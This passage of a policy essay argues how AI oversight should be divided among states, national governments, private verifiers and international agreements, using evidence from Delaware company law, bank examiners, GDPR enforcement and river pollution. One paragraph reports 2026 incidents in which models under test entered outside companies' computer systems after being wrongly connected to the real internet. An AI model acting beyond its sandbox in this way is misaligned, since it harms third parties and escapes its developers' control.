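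A tax break does not prove harm, since Oates and Schwab's efficient communities also leave capital untaxed. But the Virginia estimate should worry any state that wants to regulate AI through its data centres. If one state required data centres to check who was training large models on their servers, developers could train in another state. The first state would lose investment, and the rule would make few people safer. A national rule would be harder to avoid, though a developer could still go abroad.

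The finding that greater mobility favours central control is about the mobility of residents. *Oates' Decentralization Theorem with Household Mobility* (Bloch and Zenginobuz, 2011), an earlier version of that work, also showed that mobility and spillovers can substitute for each other, so the more mobile people are, the smaller the spillover needed to make central control better. In the basic version of the model, mobility lowers local taxes only when the spillover is partial. It has no effect on them when there is no spillover (κ = 0) or when the benefit reaches both places equally.

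This adds little to the case for consolidating the present frontier laws, because people do not relocate because of them. It adds more if developers are the ones moving and the rule depends on where they are located, although the model describes only households. Under a market-access rule, a developer's move changes neither its duties nor anyone's protection.

### Threats to leave

In Tiebout's model, no household is big enough to bargain with a town, and if one leaves, another takes its place. But frontier developers are few and large. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, RAISE covers only a handful in practice, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. When one of them threatens to leave, a government risks losing thousands of well-paid jobs or a product that millions of people use. This gives the developer bargaining power, so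 the threat can change a law even if nobody moves.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI stayed after the act passed, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. It had also lobbied against treating such models as high-risk by default, and the final act does not do so. Many other companies and some governments wanted the same change, so Altman's threat may have made no difference.

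In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it covered every company doing business in the state, so companies could not avoid it by leaving. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, mainly on the grounds that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires much less of developers. The warning may still have had political influence, since California would lose jobs and tax revenue if a company moved to Texas, even if the law still applied to it.

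The threat to leave is more credible when a government's power depends on where the company is. In 2025 OpenAI needed the consent of California's attorney general, who oversees charitable assets in the state, to restructure its business. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had discussed leaving California if the plan met too much resistance, though OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. In October the attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for several safety commitments and a promise that OpenAI would stay in California.

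## What happened when firms could choose their regulator

An AI developer that moves its offices must still follow the rules of every place where it sells its model, so it cannot choose its regulator. In some older industries, a company or bank can pick one state or agency, and every other jurisdiction has to accept the choice. Regulators compete only if firms can choose and other jurisdictions must accept their choice. If Texas applied its own company law to every firm with Texan shareholders, a firm would gain little by incorporating in Nevada.

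When firms can choose their regulator, a government that gains fees or jobs from them has a reason to offer rules they like. This resembles Tiebout sorting, except that Tiebout's households had to live with the package they chose, whereas a firm may choose rules whose harms fall on other people.

### Delaware and the market for company law

An American company can incorporate in any state, even one where it has no staff or customers. Courts elsewhere then apply that state's law to disputes between the company's managers and its shareholders. This principle, called the internal affairs doctrine, does not cover pollution, wages or product safety. About two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have chosen Delaware, which has about a million residents. Delaware gets roughly a quarter of its revenue from incorporation taxes and fees.

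William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that this arrangement had produced a "race for the bottom". Managers decide where to incorporate, and they prefer laws that make them hard to sue. Delaware supplied such laws to earn incorporation fees, and other states followed to avoid losing business. Cary proposed federal minimum standards for company law.

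Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that managers also need investors. Suppose a state's law lets managers divert $5 from every share that would otherwise be worth $100. Informed investors will pay only $95, so the company raises less money when it sells shares. An outsider could also buy the company cheaply, move it to a state with better law and keep the gain. Roberta Romano supported this argument in 1985 with evidence that share prices rose on average around the time companies changed their state of incorporation. But companies often move as part of a larger plan, such as a series of acquisitions, and investors may have been welcoming the plan instead.

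Later studies compared what companies were worth. Robert Daines (2001) used Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. He found that among several thousand listed companies between 1981 and 1996, those incorporated in Delaware had a higher Q than similar companies incorporated elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian (2004) found that the advantage was limited to small companies and disappeared after 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, showed no advantage in any year from 1991 to 2002.

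These results count against Cary's claim that Delaware law is unusually bad for investors. They are weaker evidence against a race to the bottom, because a comparison between states would find no difference if competition had weakened every state's law equally.

Winter's argument is weakest when one shareholder controls the company, because that shareholder can change where it is incorporated after other investors have paid for their shares. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's roughly $56 billion pay package at Tesla. That June, Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas with its shareholders' approval. Other companies also left Delaware or considered leaving, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Meta was considering it.

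In March 2025 Delaware passed a law that makes it easier for controlling shareholders to block lawsuits over their deals with the company. They now usually need approval from either independent directors or the other shareholders, whereas the state's courts had required both. The law also limits which company records shareholders can demand. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld it in February 2026.

Supporters said the courts had become too strict, and they may be right. But the state acted because controlling shareholders were threatening to leave. Small shareholders could make no comparable threat. If they dislike the new law, they can sell their shares, but only at a price that already reflects it.

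### Two examiners for the same bank

American banks have been able to choose between a national and a state charter since 1863, and the choice largely determines who supervises them. Defenders say that state supervisors know local conditions and that competition removes needless rules, while critics expect supervisors to compete by being lenient. Comparing banks under different supervisors cannot show which side is right, because a bank that plans to take risks may seek out a lenient supervisor.

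Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, got around this problem. A 1994 law let federal and state examiners take turns at healthy state-chartered banks, to spare the banks two examinations in one year. The turns last 12 months, or 18 at smaller banks. Because the examiners alternate on a fixed schedule, a bank cannot arrange for a lenient one in a bad year, and bad years should be as common before federal examinations as before state ones. If federal examiners give the same banks worse ratings, the difference must come from the examiners.

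The study covered 1996 to 2010. Examiners applied identical rules and rated each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on factors such as capital, loans and management. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, undoing some of the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest in the management rating, which leaves the most room for judgement.

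After a federal visit, banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and made lower profits, but their lending growth did not slow. These effects were small, about 3–5% of a bank's normal variation for each extra quarter under a federal examiner. Some banks began adjusting their books in the two quarters before a federal visit, so the true difference between examiners may be larger than the difference in their ratings.

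The evidence points more towards state examiners being too lenient than federal examiners being too harsh. The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed. A bank whose gap was one standard deviation larger was 40% more likely to end up in severe distress. Agarwal and colleagues caution that this does not prove leniency caused the distress, and that the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero.

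State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high and where their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. The study found no sign that examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. They might have been lenient even if banks could not switch supervisors, so the rotation results alone do not show that competition weakens supervision.

The failure of Washington Mutual in 2008 is more direct evidence. The bank had $300 billion in assets, and its federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Senate investigators found that Washington Mutual alone supplied 12–15% of the agency's revenue, and they blamed slow corrective action for much of the collapse. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, had moved to the same agency in 2007 while its previous supervisors were increasing their scrutiny. Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

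Much of the cost of lenient supervision falls on people who did not choose the supervisor. A state examiner who spares a struggling bank helps local borrowers, but if the bank later fails, a national insurance fund repays its depositors. Washington Mutual would have emptied that fund if JPMorgan Chase had not taken over its assets.

### Ireland and Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives each company one lead authority for cross-border cases, the privacy regulator of the country where the company has its main European base. Other countries' regulators can object to the lead authority's draft decision, and if the disagreement continues, a board of all the national regulators settles it by vote.

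Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok. Most of them settled in Ireland before the GDPR, partly for its low corporate taxes, so they did not choose the country for its privacy regulator. But Ireland depends heavily on their taxes and jobs, and it has only about 1% of the EU's population.

On the GDPR's first day, the campaign group noyb filed complaints against Google, Facebook and Instagram, among others. Google's Irish office did not yet control the company's European data processing, so the French regulator kept the Google case and fined the company €50 million within eight months. The Facebook and Instagram complaints went to the Irish regulator, which took more than four and a half years to decide them. The comparison is rough because the legal questions differed, but those differences probably don't explain the whole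 gap in timing.

Ireland's early draft decisions were also lenient. It proposed to fine Facebook €28–36 million and to accept the company's legal basis for personalised advertising. The board rejected that legal basis, and the final fine was €210 million. Ireland proposed a fine of €30–50 million for WhatsApp and had to raise it to €225 million. It wanted no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, but the board insisted on one. The resulting €1.2 billion fine, issued in May 2023, became the largest in the GDPR's history.

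Ireland has since become stricter. It fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025 for transferring data to China, and no other regulator objected to the draft decision. By January 2026, according to DLA Piper, Ireland had imposed €4.04 billion in fines, more than half of the European total of about €7.1 billion. Its share is high partly because it supervises the largest companies. Ireland had collected only about €20 million of its fines, because companies don't have to pay while they appeal.

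Rules on cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, come from a separate EU law with no lead authority. France can therefore enforce them against any company that serves French users, and in September 2025 it fined Google €325 million and the retailer Shein €150 million.

A new EU regulation will set deadlines for cross-border GDPR cases from April 2027. Regulators will have 12 months to investigate simple cases and 15 months for others, with up to 12 more if a case is complex. The deadlines should reduce delay, but the company's home regulator will still lead each case. The EU has avoided this arrangement for frontier AI by having the AI Office supervise general-purpose models wherever their developers are based.

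### Private regulators for AI

Some proposals would deliberately give AI developers a choice, among private regulators instead of governments. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) set out the idea, and Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, developed it. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic. Their plan works as follows:

1. A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
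2. It licenses several private regulators, which design their own tests and technical requirements.
3. Each developer must buy regulation from one of them and may switch to another.
4. A regulator that fails to achieve the outcomes loses its licence.

The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and convenience but not on safety, because all of them must achieve the same outcomes.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a voluntary version. A government commission would license private bodies to set standards for developers and audit them yearly. A certified developer could not be sued for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball would prefer a federal law, but a state could adopt the scheme without adding to the patchwork, because the private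 bodies would work across state lines.

Ball's starting point is that people distrust monopolies in most of the economy but take for granted that regulation should be one. He expects several problems with a single government regulator of AI:

- Developers know more than the agency does, so officials come to rely on their judgement.
- Lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose work AI threatens would lobby the agency to slow the technology down.
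- Agencies adopt new technology late, although good oversight of AI will probably require using AI.
- Congress may not pay for the work. The agency that enforces export controls on AI chips lacks money and modern computers despite support from both parties.
- Developers may not trust a government agency with commercial secrets.

The point about lobbying implies that consolidation could make rules too strict as well as too weak, because every group with a grievance could lobby the same office. The point about expertise would also apply to private regulators, because they would recruit from the same small pool of specialists, and Ball accepts that at least some of their expertise would probably come from the AI industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could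 be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from nothing.

### What legislatures have done with the idea

Legislatures have adopted the private bodies more readily than the protection from lawsuits. A California bill would have given developers immunity for harm caused by certified models, according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Legislators replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed that too, as the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. Governor Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. Under its text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The state has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an auditor. A companion law creates a public registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

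The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) authorised a pilot with up to five private verifiers. According to Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, developers that pass verification will gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. Virginia has so far only ordered a study, and the report is due in November 2026.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* is closest to Ball's plan. Courts would presume that the developer of a verified model was not liable, and an injured person would need clear and convincing evidence of misconduct to overcome the presumption.

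| Measure | Status | Must developers use a verifier? | Effect on lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | No | Courts may consider the audit |
| Connecticut pilot | Law since May 2026 | No | A verified developer can use the result as evidence |
| Ohio HB 628 | Had not passed the House by May 2026 | No | Strong presumption that the developer is not liable |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July version | Not law; sponsors have since revised it | Yes, for the largest | Not its main incentive, since the duty is compulsory |

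### What would keep private regulators strict

Ball's main safeguard is collective punishment. If a private regulator overlooks serious failings, the government can revoke its licence, and all of its clients lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful developer should therefore avoid a regulator known for leniency, because it could lose its own protection after another client's accident.

The threat of revocation may be too small to deter a developer from choosing a lenient regulator. Suppose a strict certificate costs $30 million a year, a lenient one costs $10 million, and protection from lawsuits is worth $500 million to the developer. If the lenient regulator adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an accident that leads to revocation, the developer expects to lose $5 million a year but saves $20 million, so it chooses the lenient regulator. If the accident would do $10 billion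 of damage to other people, their expected losses rise by $100 million a year.

Without the protection, a developer that expected to pay for all the damage from an accident would choose the strict regulator. But a court might award much less, or the developer might be unable to pay. Ball also has serious objections to relying on lawsuits, because juries award very different sums for similar injuries and only about half of the money reaches victims. One of his variations would address much of the problem by limiting full protection to smaller accidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of damage.

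Private regulators would also depend heavily on each client because there are so few AI developers. If three regulators shared five clients, most would lose at least half their business if one of their clients left. Washington Mutual supplied a much smaller share of its supervisor's revenue. The government might hesitate to revoke a regulator's licence if that exposed two of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once.

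Hadfield and Clark rely instead on measured outcomes. This could work for fraud or faulty medical advice, which happen often enough to count, but it works badly for catastrophes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe each year is 1% under strict regulation and 2% under lenient regulation. The chance of a decade without one is then about 90% under the strict regulator and 82% under the lenient one, so the government would usually see no difference between their records.

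The government would have to inspect the private regulators' work as well as their results. *Both eyes open* (2023) models how governments might pay private regulators and warns against rewarding them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. It recommends paying them by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. Private regulation would therefore still require a government with enough expertise to find what the regulators missed.

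Legislators have written other safeguards. California's law forbids auditors to accept pay that depends on the result. Ohio's attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved caused the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, though the verifier might get a chance to correct the problem first. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved fell short on safety, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and that the developer had failed to make the recommended repairs. That exception would give verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing.

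The same text would make safety depend on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Reasonable verifiers could differ widely on that, much as bank examiners differed most when rating management. The developer hires the verifier, so the developer could look for one whose judgement it liked.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested a remedy. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles when the true figure was 59%. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) gave some factories randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a common fund and subject to surprise checks. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and these factories cut their pollution. A similar arrangement for AI would keep several verifiers, and so several methods of testing, but developers could no longer choose their own verifier.

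### Who bears the cost of a lax choice

Letting firms choose their regulator does the least damage when the people a lax rule would harm can penalize the firm for choosing it. Investors can do this when a company first sells its shares, by paying less for them, which may be why researchers have not found that Delaware law makes companies worth less. Investors lose most of that power once a controlling shareholder can change the rules. Bank depositors have little reason to care which agency supervises their bank, because their deposits are insured. A Facebook user in Spain has no say in where Meta puts its European headquarters.

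When the people at risk have no such influence, someone else has to be able to correct a lenient regulator. Europe's board of regulators did this when it raised the Irish regulator's fines. In American banking the correction was only partial, because state examiners could reverse some federal downgrades at the next examination.

AI falls on both sides of this line. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays will pay for many of the software's mistakes, so it has reason to insist on a certificate from a strict verifier, and developers who want its business have reason to get one. Competition among verifiers could work well there. But if someone uses a frontier model to attack a city's water supply, most of the victims will be neither the developer's customers nor its investors, so nobody in that market is choosing a verifier on their behalf.

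## Harms and benefits that cross borders

Governments that set AI rules tend to count only the benefits to their own people, which matters more the further a rule's protection spreads beyond their borders. Nearly all the benefit stays in a city that chooses fairer software for its own housing office, but if the city makes a developer guard a dangerous model properly, nearly all the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

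### How far each task reaches

The table ranks seven kinds of harm by the share of a rule's benefit that goes to people outside the jurisdiction that made the rule. The ranking is based on reasoning about where the victims would be, not on measurement.

| What the rule guards against | Benefit to outsiders | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A government's own misuse of AI | Almost none | Its own residents bear the mistakes |
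| Discrimination in hiring | Small | Most applicants live near the job, though employers in many states buy the same software |
| Noise, water use and smoke from data centres | Small, except near a border | The effects fade with distance |
| Harm to children from chatbots | Moderate | Developers can vary protections by state but often change the product for everyone |
| Cyberattacks | Large | Attackers can strike from anywhere with a model from anywhere |
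| Theft of model weights | Nearly all | A thief can run the copy in any country |
| Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Nearly all | The victims could be anywhere |

Some harms are mostly local. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to process claims and wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Michigan's courts, legislators and voters could hold the agency to account, and a stricter rule in Ohio would not have helped the victims.

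Hiring is slightly less local because one software supplier can serve thousands of employers. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, after he was rejected for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies that its software discriminates. In 2025 a federal judge let older applicants across the country join the age-discrimination claim. If one city's audit led a supplier to correct the kind of discrimination Mobley alleges, applicants in other cities would benefit too.

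A data centre mainly affects people nearby, but some of them may live in another state. To power a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, xAI installed gas turbines just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's regulators decide what the turbines may emit, but some of the people who breathe the air live in Tennessee and can't vote in Mississippi.

Chatbot safeguards can apply in a single state or spread beyond it. A developer can check ages in one state and not in the next, so a state can protect its own children without waiting for others. But in August 2025 the parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, and the next month the company introduced parental controls well beyond California.

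Securing a hospital's computers against cyberattacks mainly helps that hospital's patients, while making an AI model harder to misuse helps possible victims everywhere. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, recently suffered a cyberattack. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. Even very strict British rules for developers could not stop an attacker from using a model trained abroad.

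Stolen or leaked weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, spread even more easily. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Someone posted them online within about a week, and Meta could not recall the copies. LLaMA was not dangerous by today's standards, but a leak of a far more capable model would be just as hard to reverse.

Incidents in 2026 showed how a failure of control can cross borders before a model is released. Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that models under test had entered outside companies' computer systems. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The harm was limited, but the affected companies, which could have been in any country, had no say in how the developers ran the tests. Market-access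 rules might not have covered the tests.

For tasks at this end of the range, even a large jurisdiction keeps little of the benefit. With two equal districts, κ cannot exceed a half, but with many jurisdictions, outsiders can receive nearly all of the benefit. California has about 12% of the US population, so if it makes a model safer for all Americans equally, 88% of the benefit goes to people in other states. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, close to Ohio's share of the US population. A federal regulator whose rules protect the whole world therefore has almost as much reason to do too little as Ohio would if its rules protected the whole country. Population is a crude measure, since a rich country may have more to lose from an AI disaster, but differences in wealth are too small to close the gap.

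### Weakest links and best shots

The right remedy also depends on how the efforts of different jurisdictions combine. Often they add up, so a tonne less smoke from Ohio cleans the air about as much as a tonne less from Indiana. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other possibilities. In a weakest-link good, everyone gets the lowest level that anyone provides. A sea wall around an island works this way, because the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. In a best-shot good, everyone gets the highest level that anyone provides. If five laboratories look for a way to detect a hidden flaw in a model and publish what they find, everyone can use the best method.

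Guarding model weights is close to a weakest-link good, since a thief can take the worst-guarded copy. Preventing catastrophe has some of the same character when several countries have developers whose models could cause one. Suppose three countries prevent a disaster from starting on their territory with probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.80. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster altogether is

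0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.78

If both careful countries became perfect, the figure would rise only to 0.80. If the third country improved from 0.80 to 0.90, the figure would rise to 0.88. Economists call this milder version of Hirshleifer's rule a weaker-link good. Extra effort by the careful countries still helps a little, whereas under the strict rule it would not help at all.

A national authority controls only one of the three numbers. If the United States is one of the careful countries, moving oversight from the states to Washington can add less than one percentage point to the joint chance. If the United States has the lowest number, perhaps because some states leave developers unregulated, a federal regulator that raised it to 0.99 would lift the joint chance to 0.97. Consolidation within one country can therefore matter a great deal, but only if that country's oversight is the weak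 one, and it does not fix weak oversight elsewhere.

The example overstates how much depends on the laxest country. Only a few countries have developers near the frontier, so lax rules elsewhere matter only if someone trains or runs a dangerous model there. Good defences can also limit the damage when another country fails to prevent a disaster. A vaccine or a software patch is a best-shot good, so the first country to produce one can protect people even if it could not stop the disaster itself.

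Governments also have less incentive to free-ride on weakest-link goods. If efforts add up, a government can save money and rely on its neighbours' work. If safety equals the lowest effort, a government that cuts back lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride least with weakest-link goods and most with best-shot ones, and laboratory experiments strongly confirmed it. The players took turns, so later players could see what others had done, but governments often can't see how carefully another country guards its models.

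The remaining difficulty is that jurisdictions prefer different levels of strictness. In the two-district example, people in district 1 would choose a strictness of 1 on their own, and people in district 2 would choose 3. If the lower level determines everyone's safety, district 2 gains nothing by going above 1, so both districts settle at 1 and total surplus is −2.00. A common level of 2 would raise total surplus to −1.23. District 1 would lose 0.31 and district 2 would gain 1.08, so district 2 could fully compensate district 1 and still gain 0.77.

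The reverse happens when developers sell one model everywhere and follow the strictest state's law, which raises everyone to 3. American states regulating the same few companies are closer to that case, while countries with rival developers of their own are closer to the weakest link.

### What happens to rivers at borders

Rivers offer an easier test than AI of whether governments neglect their neighbours, because water carries pollution in a known direction. The US Clean Water Act of 1972 set national standards but let states take over permitting and enforcement. States did so at different times, so Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies*, could compare water quality at the same places before and after the state upstream took control. The data came from 501 monitoring stations between 1973 and 1995.

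After an upstream state took control, an index of water quality downstream was 4% lower. Sigman put the environmental cost at $17 million in 1983, which is small compared with another study's estimate that the act was worth $11 billion a year. The finding is also somewhat fragile, since the effect fell to 2% and was no longer statistically significant when annual averages replaced summer ones. Water also did not clearly worsen on the upstream side of the border, where pollution flowing to the neighbour should also have shown up.

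States had discretion over how to apply the national standards, even though the standards were formally binding. Permit limits for similar sewage works varied by several orders of magnitude. Arkansas refused to impose some federal limits on its towns, and officials at the Environmental Protection Agency thought it unrealistic to use their only sanction, taking back the programme. Sigman concluded that national standards do not stop free riding if states have such discretion.

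*Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (Lipscomb and Mobarak, 2017) had a stronger design because county borders in Brazil moved. Counties often split, and their number rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000. A monitoring station in the middle of a county could end up near the edge of a new one, while the station and the river stayed the same. Lipscomb and Mobarak followed 372 pairs of stations and measured biochemical oxygen demand, a sign of sewage in the water.

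Pollution rose by about 3% for each extra border that the river crossed between two stations, and by 1.5–3% for each kilometre closer a station was to the point where the river left the county. These two effects combined meant that a typical county split raised pollution by about 9%, which brought an average station close to the level at which water becomes unfit for recreation. Counties are partly responsible for sewers and for where people may build. Satellite images showed slightly more growth in night-time lights along stretches of river that were at the downstream end of a county after the borders changed.

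Counties that split might have been heading for dirtier water anyway. Lipscomb and Mobarak tested for this by pretending that the splits had happened some years earlier, and found no significant border effects. They also found no clear pattern for pollution from soil erosion, which a county cannot easily steer towards its neighbour.

Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. In *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers*, Hatfield and Kosec found that American metropolitan areas with more local governments had dirtier air, and estimated that the extra pollution lowers house values by at least 3%. Sigman studied rivers around the world and found that decentralised countries had higher levels of a pollutant that travels between jurisdictions, but not of one that stays local. Levels of both pollutants also varied more from place to place within federal countries, as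 Oates would expect if local governments fit policy to local conditions. Results for rivers that cross national borders are less certain, because the estimates in *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* depended on how the analysis adjusted for differences between countries.

These effects are real but modest, and they are a poor guide to how much governments will neglect AI risks to people outside their borders. A river carries only part of its pollution over the border, whereas nearly all the benefit of securing a frontier model goes to outsiders. People downstream can also measure the water and complain, as Oklahoma did about a sewage plant in Arkansas, but people in one country usually can't check how well another country's developers guard their models.

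### When neglect corrects itself

*Interregional Spillovers in the Presence of Perfect and Imperfect Household Mobility* (Wellisch, 1994) presents a model in which governments that care only about their own residents still make the right choices for everyone, provided people can move between regions at no cost. A region that makes life worse for its neighbours then attracts their residents. The newcomers crowd the land and push down wages until people are equally well off in both places, so the region shares the harm it caused. If people are attached to their region for cultural or national reasons, at least one of two regions provides too little of the public good. Limited mobility is the realistic assumption for AI, because few people will move over AI rules and most have no right to settle in whatever country they like.

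Ogawa and Wildasin (2007), in *Think Locally, Act Locally*, reached a similar result for businesses. Suppose a fixed number of data centres with gas turbines must go in either Easton or Weston. Each data centre gives its host town a full dose of smoke and the other town half a dose. A full dose costs Easton's people $2 million and Weston's $1 million.

- A data centre in Easton does $2.5 million of harm: $2 million in Easton and $0.5 million in Weston.
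- A data centre in Weston does $2 million of harm: $1 million in each town.

Data centres should therefore pay $0.5 million more to locate in Easton, and they will even if neither town cares about the other. Easton knows that a data centre it turns away will go to Weston and still cost Easton $1 million, so it charges only for the additional $1 million it would avoid by turning the data centre away. By the same reasoning, Weston charges $0.5 million, which makes the difference between the two taxes the required $0.5 million.

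The result holds only if the total amount of capital is fixed, each unit of capital does the same damage wherever it goes, the same proportion of damage crosses every border, and towns are free to tax capital. Ogawa and Wildasin note that their result does not cover spillovers from public spending. AI safety rules break the main conditions because they are meant to reduce the danger from each model or to stop some models from being built. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that Wellisch's and Ogawa and Wildasin's results are perhaps "idiosyncratic exceptions" to the general view that spillovers cause inefficiency.

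The model fits the siting of data centres better. Ogawa and Wildasin show that if a national government caps total pollution and sells permits for it, local taxes on the permits can distribute the pollution efficiently. Washington could do the same for pollution from AI data centres and let counties compete to attract or repel them. But someone would still have to choose the national total, and the counties would not choose it well by themselves.

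### Grants and floors

The matching grants that Oates proposed pay a government for the benefits it gives to outsiders. If an Ohio programme protected all Americans equally, the federal government would have to add about $28 to every dollar the state spent, which would effectively make it a federal programme. Grants therefore suit tasks that mostly benefit local residents, such as defending a town's computers.

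Congress created a grant of this kind in 2021 for state and local cybersecurity. It covered 90% of the cost of most projects in the first year and ten percentage points less each year after that. The main American proposals on frontier AI would instead impose duties on companies. Britain's latest Budget put another £500 million into AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but as direct national spending rather than a match for local money.

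Evidence from Canada confirms that matching grants change behaviour. When the federal government capped them for some provinces, those provinces cut the spending that the grants matched. States can also abuse these grants by relabelling other spending to qualify. The same logic supports a federal charge on spending that hurts outsiders. Agrawal and colleagues report that, of six American policies, subsidies to lure firms from other states had the strongest case for such a charge. Tax breaks for data centres might count as such subsidies.

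In the two-district example with κ at 0.2, a federal floor of 1.4 would raise district 1 from its own choice of 0.8 and leave district 2 at 2.4. Total surplus would rise from −1.24 to −1.05, close to the best possible −1.04 and well above the −1.23 from a single uniform level. Any floor between 1 and 2 gives a higher surplus than either local choice or the uniform level. However, district 1 loses 0.15 under the 1.4 floor, so it would not agree to it without compensation.

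The draft SAFE AI Act would set a floor for frontier developers. A floor also suits weakest-link goods, because it raises the lowest level directly. But it does not restrain a strict state whose rules impose costs on people elsewhere. Sigman's results suggest that a floor protects neighbours only if the enforcer has reason to care about them. SAFE would put federal evaluators inside the companies, which would avoid the enforcement problem that arose under the Clean Water Act.

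### Compacts and mutual recognition

States can also bind themselves through an interstate compact, in which each state commits to act in return for the others' commitments and so benefits from their efforts as well as its own. Congress must consent to any compact that would increase the states' power and reduce the federal government's. Delaware, New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania and the federal government have managed the Delaware River under a compact since 1961.

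There is some evidence from Brazil that committees bringing upstream and downstream counties together help. Lipscomb and Mobarak found almost no rise in pollution towards the border where these committees existed, compared with about 2% per kilometre elsewhere. However, only 23 monitoring stations were in areas with committees, and the estimated difference between the two groups is too imprecise to be sure of.

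Compacts have trouble attracting places that expect to lose by joining. France eventually required every town to join a group of towns that share services. Agrawal and colleagues report that, among the towns that had held out, urban ones had to accept more building and rural ones lost services such as libraries to larger towns. Towns that had joined voluntarily did not suffer these effects. A voluntary compact on AI would likewise attract the states that already wanted strict rules, while the lax states they worried about would have little reason to join.

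The state laws on frontier AI are similar but do not form a compact, so California could weaken SB 53 next year without New York's consent.

Mutual recognition, in which one jurisdiction accepts another's tests, audits or licences, avoids duplicated work but lets developers take their models to the most lenient tester. Mutual recognition improves incentives when jurisdictions can refuse to recognise poor work. In aviation, for example, the United States judged in 2021 that Mexico's regulator fell short of international standards and barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to American cities. It lifted the restriction in 2023, after Mexico had made changes. The EU's AI Act similarly lets testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU certify high-risk systems for the European market, but only if those bodies meet European requirements or equivalent ones.

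### Britain's Manchester Compact

No government can impose a floor on other countries, so they have to agree to one. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and proposed four commitments:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
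- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Spillovers help to explain this order, because if Britain acted alone, its companies would bear costs for a benefit that went mostly to other countries. Every other country can reason the same way. Britain is not waiting for an international agreement to act on cyber defence, where more of the benefit stays at home. A bill already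 under way would tighten security rules for health, energy and water services and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

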